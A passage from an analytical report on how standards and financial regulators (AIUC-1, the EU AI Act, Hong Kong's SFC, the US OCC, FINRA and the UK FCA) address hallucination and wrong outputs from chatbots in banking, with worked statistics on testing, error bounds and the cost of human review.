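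European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that should make words such as "appropriate" more concrete. The first to appear in support of the Act, EN 18286, is again a process standard and covers a provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A draft on cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The standard on accuracy is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for that project, although DIN had listed an earlier project covering both accuracy and robustness in May 2025.

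A published standard gains its full legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it first reviews each standard against the Act. If it then cites the standard, systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the law. Until a standard for accuracy is cited, providers have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is appropriate and be ready to defend their choice.

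### AIUC-1

Of the four, AIUC-1 has the most direct requirements on hallucination. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The standard covers agents in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC reproduced the 15 July 2026 release in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

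| Domain | Requirements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Security | B001, B002 | Testing against adversarial inputs, and detecting them |
| Safety | C003, C010 | Safeguards against harmful outputs, and third-party tests of them |
| Reliability | D001, D002 | Safeguards against hallucinated outputs, and third-party tests of them |
| Accountability | E002, E003 | Plans for harmful outputs and hallucinations that hurt customers |

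The third-party tests in C010 and D002 must take place at least every three months. Under D001, a company should use measures such as fact-checking, flags on uncertain answers, citations and source reliability checks. Displaying a confidence level is optional.

Under C003, harmful outputs include angry responses, offensive content and "high-risk advice", so the standard covers wrong advice under safety. But the safeguards it suggests are restricting high-risk recommendations and requiring disclaimers. A disclaimer on the credit card advice would have done little to help the man with rent arrears.

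E003 closely fits the pension case. It requires a plan for hallucinations that cause "substantial customer financial loss", with a named owner and steps to put things right. The company should decide in advance how it will tell customers and whether it can freeze the system. The requirements for human review are weaker. C007, which covers flagging high-risk outputs for a person, is optional, and even a company that selects it doesn't have to set up a procedure for reviewing what it flags.

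The standard contains one number related to performance. Under E004, a company defines which changes to its system need formal approval, and AIUC's examples include a change of 10 per cent in test performance. If new source documents cut the share of correct pension answers from 98 to 90 per cent, the drop would be smaller than 10 per cent, but customers would get five times as many wrong answers. The 10 per cent figure is only an example, and a bank can choose a stricter trigger.

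myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an undated copy of D002, lists it as mandatory for systems that generate text or speech. The test report must describe the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of any fixes. ElevenLabs, a voice technology company with the certificate, describes results as pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A buyer who sees such a report learns something about the model's behaviour, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone wouldn't provide.

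The testing arrangements are more controversial. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's controls and helps to close them. It then runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence. AIUC itself issues the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his account of the steps matches AIUC's.

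In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC also sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

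The reply is somewhat convincing for large losses that lead to claims, but less so for small ones. If a thousand borrowers each pay £270 more than they expected, they lose £270,000 in total, but most may never complain, and an insurer pays nothing for a loss that nobody claims. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance companies can create "correlated false confidence".

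Zeltser also notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and that the company seeking certification decides which of its agents to submit. A bank that buys a certified chatbot should check that the certificate covers the model version, tools and data that chatbot uses, and ask for the latest quarterly results. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, and a model can change a good deal in that time.

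### A sound process around an unreliable model

The main objection to management system standards is that an organisation can follow an orderly process and still have a model that is often wrong. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, calls it a "category error" to offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because the certificate covers the organisation rather than the particular system the Act regulates.

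The bank could satisfy an auditor even if its chatbot got 10 per cent of pension questions wrong. It might have assessed the impact, set an error limit of 12 per cent, tested the chatbot every month and told customers that answers may contain mistakes, and its managers might have approved the remaining risk.

Defenders of these standards can reply that the tolerable error rate depends on the use. A single limit for both the budgeting tip and the pension decision would either ban useful tips or allow ruinous pension answers. ISO and IEC couldn't sensibly set one number in a standard that also covers medical software and factory robots.

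That is a good argument against a universal limit, but organisations can still tell people which limit they chose. The AI Act lets the provider choose the figure but requires it to declare the system's accuracy. A future edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could do the same. Standards bodies could also set limits for narrow uses, such as stating the tax-free share of a pension, where there is one right answer and the cost of a mistake is easy to estimate.

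The process is still useful, because a bank that measures its errors every month has a chance of reducing them. Without counting them, it wouldn't know whether its error rate was 1 per cent or 10. But a declared rate is only as reliable as the test used to measure it.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the bank puts 300 pension questions to its chatbot and every answer is correct. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. If the cases are independent and representative of what customers ask, the probability of n correct answers in a row is again (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate. Statisticians find the 95 per cent upper bound by asking which error rate would make such a run only 5 per cent likely:

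(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean answers, the bound is 1 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower, but the bank's test hasn't ruled out a rate just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers still possible in 100,000 conversations |
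|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Showing that an error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many test cases. A pensions specialist can mark 300 answers in a few days, but 30,000 would take most of a year or more. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST acknowledges that some characteristics may be "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice". Very rare abuse is a good example, since showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations with no abuse in any of them.

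The calculation also shows a weakness in the bank's own control, which held back a release if more than six of 300 answers were wrong. Six errors is 2 per cent of the sample, but the upper bound on the true error rate is then about 3.9 per cent. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3 per cent would pass about one time in five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent, the bank could accept at most one wrong answer in 300.

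Model updates reduce the value of old results. Four quarterly tests of 300 questions with no failures would support an upper bound of 0.25 per cent on the failure rate if nothing had changed during the year. If the supplier replaced the model before the last test, only the last 300 answers certainly describe the chatbot that customers now use. AIUC also lists changes to system prompts, retrieval sources, guardrails and the customer population as ones that should prompt a new assessment. Some older evidence may still be relevant after a small change, but there is no general formula for how much.

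Reporting only the best of several attempts is also misleading. If the bank tries 14 versions of its prompt, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, there is about an even chance that at least one will answer a fresh set of 300 questions perfectly. The bank should choose a version first and then test it on questions it hasn't used before.

**Dependent cases** shrink the sample. The bank might write 30 basic questions and have a program reword each one ten times. A chatbot that doesn't know the rule behind a question will probably get most of its ten versions wrong, so the 300 cases contain less information than they appear to. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

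effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 cases count as about 55 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 to about 5.5 per cent. The bank can't estimate ρ from a test with no errors, because every result is the same. It has to use earlier tests that contained errors, or assume that ρ = 1 and count only 30 cases.

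Automated graders make large tests affordable, but they miss some errors. If a grader catches a share s of wrong answers and finds none in a test of n answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(n · s). With a grader that catches 70 per cent, the bank's bound rises from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, but testing 30,000 answers instead of 300 would more than make up for that. However, s may be far lower for the errors that matter. If the grader is a language model that learned the same out-of-date tax rule as the chatbot, it will mark that mistake as correct however many questions the bank adds. The bank can estimate s by giving the grader answers that a specialist already knows to be wrong, including plausible ones.

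All these figures are also reliable only if the test questions resemble those customers ask. Pension experts may write precise questions that include every necessary fact, but real customers leave out their age, mix up two pensions and ask about both at once. A random sample of questions from the chat logs is usually better, if the bank removes personal data and a specialist can establish the right answers.

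### How far the safeguards work

The standards recommend broadly similar technical measures: answers based on approved sources, refusal when the model is unsure, output filters, and human review. There is reasonable evidence that each can help, though little of it comes from banking.

**Retrieval from approved sources** reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without retrieval. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do better. Retrieval also roughly halved the rate of invented software packages in the study described earlier.

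A model can give more wrong answers with poorly retrieved documents than with none. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with documents that didn't contain enough information to answer the question. One of Google's Gemma models answered 10 per cent of questions wrongly without documents and 66 per cent wrongly with the inadequate ones, apparently because the extra text made it less likely to say that it didn't know. A bank should therefore test questions its documents don't cover as well as those they do. Citations don't guarantee a correct answer either, because a link to the right page doesn't prove that the page supports the answer.

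**Abstention** addresses that problem. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence with a separate judgement of whether the documents were sufficient, and used both to decide when the model should answer. This raised the proportion of its answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent, a modest gain. The choice of model may matter more, because rates of guessing differ widely on Artificial Analysis's test. Some customers will get no answer when the model abstains, so the bank needs staff who can take those questions.

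**Output filters** work best when the bank can define what they should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes input and output filters trained to stop people from extracting dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to under 5 per cent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The result is impressive, but it covers a narrow category of content under attack and doesn't show that a filter can recognise a false pension limit. For that, the bank would still need the table of approved figures described earlier.

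**Human review** is the only one of the four that could catch all three kinds of output failure, but people tend to trust the machine they are checking. This is called automation bias, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

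Adding a person doesn't always improve on the software, either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where the person was better at the task than the AI. This supports having a pensions specialist, rather than whoever is free, approve a chatbot's pension answers. However, most of the experiments involved decisions made with AI support, which isn't quite the same as approving a chatbot's text.

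The number of answers also makes review difficult. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the bank's 500 daily fee answers needs almost 17 hours, and 490 of those answers are correct. Reviewing only flagged answers takes less time, but the reviewer never sees a confident mistake that the flagging system missed.

The bank can combine the measures, but it shouldn't estimate their joint effect by just multiplying their failure rates. Starting from a 2 per cent error rate, a filter that catches 80 per cent of mistakes and a reviewer who catches half of the rest would leave 0.2 per cent, or one wrong answer a day. But the mistakes that get past the filter are likely to be more plausible, and so harder for the reviewer to spot. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, an average of 1.6 wrong answers a day will reach customers. The bank can check which figure is closer by adding known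 mistakes to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

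## Rules for financial firms that use language models

Banks had to deal with wrong outputs long before they had chatbots. A credit model that predicts too few defaults can cost a bank millions even if its servers run normally and nobody has tampered with its code. Banks handle this risk by validating, monitoring and challenging their models, which is called model risk management. It suits errors like the false pension figure better than information security does, because it allows for a model being wrong even when it runs normally. But regulators disagree about whether to apply it to language models, and the American banking agencies have so far left language models out of their guidance.

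### How banks check a model

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued the best-known guidance on model risk. It traced model risk to inaccurate outputs and to the use of a sound model for something it wasn't built to do.

Under this approach, a model's developers write down its purpose, data and assumptions. People who didn't build it then validate it by examining whether the method makes sense, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it after release. The 2011 guidance called the principle behind this "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed.

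For a credit model, the comparison with real outcomes is simple. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 300 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

If 420 borrowers default, the result is seven standard deviations too high, and the validator has good reason to reject the model. (Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a careful validator would allow a wider range.)

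Model risk management suits the loan-fee chatbot well. A validator who finds it quoting £30 for a £300 fee can record a wrong output without knowing whether a guess, a typing mistake or an intruder caused it. The second source of model risk, misuse, is also common. If the bank builds a chatbot to explain its products and branch staff start using it to recommend them, they are misusing it even if the model works as well as before.

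One limitation of model risk management comes from its origins in bank supervision. The 2011 guidance described the consequences of model risk as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. At least until she complains, a customer who pays £270 more than she expected costs the bank nothing, so this description can leave out her loss.

### Where language models strain the discipline

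A bank can check a credit model's output a year later against whether the borrower paid. To validate a chatbot, which produces paragraphs, the bank has to turn each answer into something it can count, such as whether the fee is right and whether a necessary warning is included. The choice of criteria can change the result a great deal, as it did in Saturn's test, where more than half of the failures were omissions.

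Advice is harder still, because two competent advisers may disagree about the same answer. Suppose they each mark 300 answers and pass 270 of them. They give the same mark to 270 answers, which sounds like good agreement. But two people who each passed 90 per cent of the answers at random would agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

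κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was weak on failures, as the advisers agreed on only 15 of the 45 answers that at least one of them failed. The bank can still report a 10 per cent failure rate, but it should also report the disagreement, because a different adviser might have failed quite different answers.

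The third difficulty is that most banks rent their language models. A validator can read a credit model's formula and question each variable, but usually can't see a rented language model's weights or training data, and so has to rely mainly on testing its outputs. The bank can still inspect the parts it controls, including the chatbot's instructions, source documents and filters, so it makes more sense to validate the whole chatbot than the model alone.

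Because of these difficulties, validation gives weaker assurance for a chatbot than for a credit model, but it is still worth doing.

### Hong Kong's circular of November 2024

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) applied model risk management directly to language models in a circular of 12 November 2024, which took effect immediately. The circular is for licensed corporations, such as asset managers, hedge funds and other firms in the securities and futures markets. Firms in these markets were already using language models to answer clients' questions, summarise information and write research reports, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The circular also covers products that firms buy from others, as A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* notes.

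The circular has four core principles:

| Core principle | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Senior management responsibilities | Put qualified people in charge of the model throughout its life, and identify high-risk uses |
| AI model risk management | Validate, test and monitor the model, and reduce the risk of hallucination |
| Cybersecurity and data risk management | Protect the model against attacks, and client data against leaks |
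| Third-party provider risk management | Assess the supplier and whether its model suits the firm's use |

The second principle covers hallucination and the third covers attacks, so a firm can't answer a question about false outputs by pointing to its security controls. The two principles overlap in validation, which should also test whether the cybersecurity and data controls work, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), a law firm's summary.

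Freshfields notes that the senior management principle covers procuring a model as well as developing one. Staff from the business, risk, compliance and technology functions need enough competence between them to manage the model. A firm can delegate some of the work to another company in its group but remains responsible for complying with the rules.

Under model risk management, the people who develop a model should, where practicable, be separate from those who validate and approve it. The firm should validate the model before use and again after any material change. Tests should cover the whole process from the user's question to the final answer, including any document retrieval, content filters and prompt management. The firm should continue monitoring the model after release, particularly when markets change or it trains the model on new data. It should document the results.

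The SFC also warns firms about products marketed as eliminating hallucination. Debevoise reports that a firm should assess the reliability of such a product itself, because these products have turned out to have limitations. The firm remains accountable for the output whatever measures it takes.

**High-risk uses.** The SFC generally regards investment recommendations, investment advice and investment research for clients as high-risk. These uses bring extra duties:

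- The firm works to improve factual accuracy to a level that suits the use.
- A person reviews the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.
- The firm tests whether rewording a prompt changes the output.
- A client-facing system tells clients every time they use it that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate. For other uses, one prominent disclosure may be enough.
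- Testing and monitoring continue even though a person reviews the outputs.

A firm that plans a high-risk use must also follow the existing rules on notifying the SFC of significant changes to its business. The SFC encourages firms to discuss their plans with it early, preferably while they are still designing the service.

The test with reworded prompts is worth copying elsewhere. A client might ask "Should I move my savings into shares?" or "Is it sensible to switch my savings to equities?" The two questions mean the same, so it is a warning sign if the chatbot recommends 60 per cent shares for one and 30 per cent for the other. But a chatbot that recommends 60 per cent to everybody would pass this test. The firm therefore also needs prompts with different facts that should change the advice, such as the client needing the money next spring.

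Human review also has a gap, because checking factual accuracy wouldn't catch the advice about rent arrears. Hong Kong's code of conduct separately requires firms to make sure their investment recommendations are suitable, so a firm that reviewed only the facts could still break the rules.

A business group might object that the high-risk category is too expensive and its boundary unclear. DigiconAsia raises both points and mentions internal uses such as summarising long documents. Suppose an analyst has a model summarise a fund's prospectus, the summary leaves out an exit charge, and an adviser who reads the summary recommends the fund to a client. The omission affects the client, who never used the model. The firm could treat every such summary as high-risk, at considerable expense, or rely on the adviser to read the prospectus.

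One could also object that the category is too narrow for this report's usual examples. A question about a loan fee isn't investment advice, and most loans come from banks, which the Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervises. A January presentation by the Digital Policy Office (2026) lists the authority's guidance on consumer protection and generative AI alongside the SFC circular.

Debevoise expected the circular to influence other financial regulators. The United States took the opposite approach, but Singapore's central bank has moved in a similar direction. In November 2025 it proposed AI risk management guidelines that covered generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines called for board oversight, an inventory of AI uses and controls throughout a system's life.

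### The American exclusion of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the agencies left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving".

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the definition of a model also became narrower. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theories don't count. So if a bank pairs a language model with a table of approved fees, the guidance covers neither.

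The exclusion's effect is debatable. The 2011 definition also required quantitative output, and a paragraph about pensions isn't a quantitative estimate. But a language model produces its text by calculating probabilities, so a strict examiner could have applied the old guidance to it before the new text ruled that out.

The agencies also made the guidance much less strict for the models it does cover. The OCC states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". It expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the guidance had included language models, it would have given banks a method to follow voluntarily.

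Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, because detailed guidance on a rented model that changes every few months could soon be out of date, and banks might spend money on documents that don't make answers more accurate. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, to learn more first. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that in July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses.

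Novelty also makes independent checking more valuable, which weakens this case. Banks have decades of experience with credit models but hardly any with chatbots that discuss pensions. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to deal with the risks, even without definitive guidance. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), by a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, points out that examiners already have tools they can use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the agencies' approach to agentic AI.

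Banks can also use two resources the US Treasury has announced, an AI risk management framework for financial services and a shared glossary of AI terms. A public-private group developed both, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term follows an executive order from the autumn of 2026. A system doesn't have to be cleverer than people to count as SI, so the term includes an ordinary customer service chatbot.

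The framework creates no duties for banks, and *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It will probably still influence what banks do. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks also have a reason to prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask.

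The OCC links the framework to the April guidance in a footnote. The April model risk principles apply to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic SI. But one of the new framework's 16 components concerns model risk management. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model risk management principles may be instructive when adapted to models whose answers vary or that a supplier keeps updating. Examiners can therefore consider model risk management for language models again, though only at banks that the OCC supervises.

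Cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing are separate components. The questions below, which are illustrations, show how an examiner could use them after a chatbot quoted a tenth of the real loan fee:

| Component | What an examiner could ask |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Who was able to change the fee document, and did anyone do so without permission? |
| Performance monitoring | How many fee answers were wrong last month, and what rate would make the bank act? |
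| Testing | Did the bank test fee questions before release, and who marked the answers? |
| Model risk management | Did anybody independent of the developers challenge the decision to let the model quote fees? |

Under these components, an examiner who found no problems with cybersecurity would still have three other questions to ask. The performance component covers both kinds of calculation that safety and security specialists use. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

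The OCC illustrates one way to sort uses into risk tiers, but banks don't have to adopt it. The tier may depend on the potential consequences, how far the bank lets the system act on its own and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

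The pension chatbot is harder to assign to a risk tier. It has little agency, because the customer decides whether to withdraw her money, so a bank that looked only at agency would put it in a low tier. But a bank may also consider the effect on customers and whether a decision is reversible, and the customer may not be able to put the money back on the same terms. If the bank gave these consequences proper weight, it would treat the chatbot's pension answers as a higher risk than its answers about branch opening hours, although the same model produces both.

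**Human review.** The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The appropriate level of involvement depends on the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the use. The framework doesn't require either kind for any particular use, so a national bank has more freedom here than a Hong Kong firm that gives investment advice.

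The second kind of oversight suits some tasks better than others. A person watching an agent that sends payments in batches may be able to stop the next batch. But a chatbot's answer reaches the customer in seconds, so the person on the loop can only correct it afterwards, and only if the bank can reach the customer before she acts on it.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. A wrong fee can be a compliance problem, an operational problem or both, and the bank should manage it within those categories. This avoids a parallel bureaucracy, but it also means a bank has no obligation to add up its AI errors across departments. Five teams could each accept a 2 per cent error rate from the same supplier's model without anyone noticing that they share the problem.

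### State examiners and brokerage firms

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, the state regulators' national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a resource to help state examiners assess AI. The resource covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that it includes generative AI.

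The resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, says that states supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. Many of the largest banks have national charters, so the resource covers a smaller share of customers than of banks. Its coverage of other firms may matter more. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) includes financial technology companies among the firms concerned, and the April guidance wasn't written for them.

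State-chartered banks usually have a federal supervisor too, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A state examiner could therefore use the playbook to ask such a bank about its chatbot, while a federal examiner worked from model risk guidance that does not cover the chatbot.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms under federal law, hasn't written a separate rulebook for AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. Rule 3110 requires firms to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. If a firm uses generative AI within that system, for example to review employees' emails, FINRA expects the firm's procedures to address model risk management, data integrity and the model's reliability and accuracy.

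FINRA gave more specific guidance in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report described hallucination and bias as risks and suggested that firms meet existing rules by keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people review outputs and check regularly for errors.

Existing rules on communications can be hard to apply to chatbots. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which a firm must supervise but doesn't generally have to approve in advance. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must usually approve before use. FINRA has stated that a chatbot's messages can fall into either group, depending on who receives them. If a chatbot writes 500 slightly different answers to the same question, a firm could treat them as 500 pieces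 of correspondence or as one retail communication with 500 versions. The second view seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since all 500 clients may get the same mistake, but a supervisor can't approve the answers before the chatbot writes them. The firm could instead approve a fixed answer and have the chatbot deliver it.

### Outcomes and named managers in Britain

The British regulator, the FCA, has also chosen not to write special rules for AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023 and requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

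The bank misinformed a customer, and she paid more than she expected. Under the Duty, the bank doesn't have to decide whether the "£30" answer was a hallucination, a reliability failure or a loss of integrity. If its own tests show that 2 per cent of fee answers are wrong, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The Duty also covers the advice about rent arrears, because that advice could lead to a bad outcome. The Duty focuses on the customer's loss, which model risk management traditionally doesn't.

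Under the Duty, the FCA judges firms by what is reasonable in the circumstances, so a firm that tested carefully and corrected mistakes quickly may have complied even though some customers lost money. Firms can't find out beforehand exactly what error rate the FCA would accept. Harm can also take years to appear. A saver who follows poor pension advice at 58 may not discover the damage until she is 75, by which time the bank will have replaced the chatbot many times. The bank therefore has to test the chatbot's answers as well as monitor outcomes.

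Britain also regulates individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

This partly answers an American opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, which asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes and rules out a committee as an answer. A British bank should be able to name a senior manager for the business the agent belongs to. But the regime has no dedicated role for AI, and a pension chatbot might come under the head of retail banking, the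 chief operations officer or the chief risk officer. The bank has to decide which in advance, because after a mistake each of them will have a reason to blame the others.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought managers needed more certainty. In January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI their firms use. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance.

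British banks also still practise model risk management. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has had its own principles in force since May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model explicitly includes qualitative output, so a paragraph about pensions can count as a model's output under these principles, whereas the American guidance applies only to quantitative estimates.

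### The price of a human reviewer

The OCC prepared its framework with the help of SI and states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The framework was one short document, and no customer was waiting for it. Financial firms that rely on human review have to review every answer a model gives, often within minutes.

A simple calculation shows when it pays. If a share p of answers is wrong, the reviewer catches a share c of those, and each one would have cost the customer an average of L, then reviewing an answer saves p · c · L. If the review costs k, it is worth doing when

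L > k / (p · c)

Suppose a review takes four minutes of a specialist who costs the bank £45 an hour, so that k is £3.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Review pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | £300 |
| 2% | 20% | £750 |
| 0.2% | 50% | £3,000 |
| 0.2% | 20% | £7,500 |

In the first row, reviewing every loan-fee answer would cost slightly more than it saves, because a mistake costs the customer £270. A pension mistake that costs £17,500 justifies review in all four rows. This supports the general approach in Hong Kong and at the OCC of tying human review to the consequences of a mistake, although where to require review depends on the firm's own figures. The table also shows that review becomes harder to justify as the model improves, because the reviewer costs the same and finds fewer mistakes.

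Reviewing answers before customers receive them also causes delays. Suppose 60 customers ask a bank pension questions between noon and one o'clock, and two reviewers are on duty. Each reviewer can handle 15 answers an hour, so half the questions are still waiting at one, and the last customer gets her answer at about two. She may be happy to wait an hour for advice about her retirement, or she may ask a free chatbot that answers at once and has no reviewer. In the second case, the bank's control has led her to use a less careful source.

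Reviewers also tend to approve what they see, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions in the mammography study. The bank may not be able to tell this from its records. If ten of 500 answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent of them, one who misses half the mistakes approves 99 per cent, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. A manager who sees an approval rate of 99 per cent can't tell whether the chatbot made ten mistakes and the reviewer missed five, or it made only five and the reviewer caught them all.

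The time spent on each answer is more informative. Nobody can check a long answer about pension tax in eight seconds. The bank should also look at what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the draft answer can check a tax limit against the rules but can't judge whether the advice suits the client, because that requires the whole conversation and perhaps the client's file. Reading those might lengthen a review from four minutes to twenty and raise its cost from £3 to £15.

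The SFC seems to recognise these weaknesses, since it expects firms to keep testing a high-risk model even when a person reviews every output. Some firms can also do the human review earlier. A specialist can approve 200 standard answers once for the chatbot to choose from, which is far less work than reviewing 500 new answers a day. The chatbot may still choose the wrong answer, and it can't respond to unusual circumstances, so this works for questions about fees and tax limits but hardly for advice.

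A firm that depends on a reviewer has to measure what share of mistakes the reviewer catches. It can plant known mistakes in the queue, but this gives only a rough figure unless it plants a lot of them. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. To halve that margin, the firm would have to plant 200 and make sure that none of them reaches a customer.

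## Chatbots outside financial regulation, liability and insurance

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's permission from those that don't, and the rules for financial firms apply only to businesses inside it. A bank's chatbot is inside because the bank is. But people also ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about their money with no bank or adviser involved, and the FCA considers those conversations outside the perimeter.

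### One recommendation from two sources

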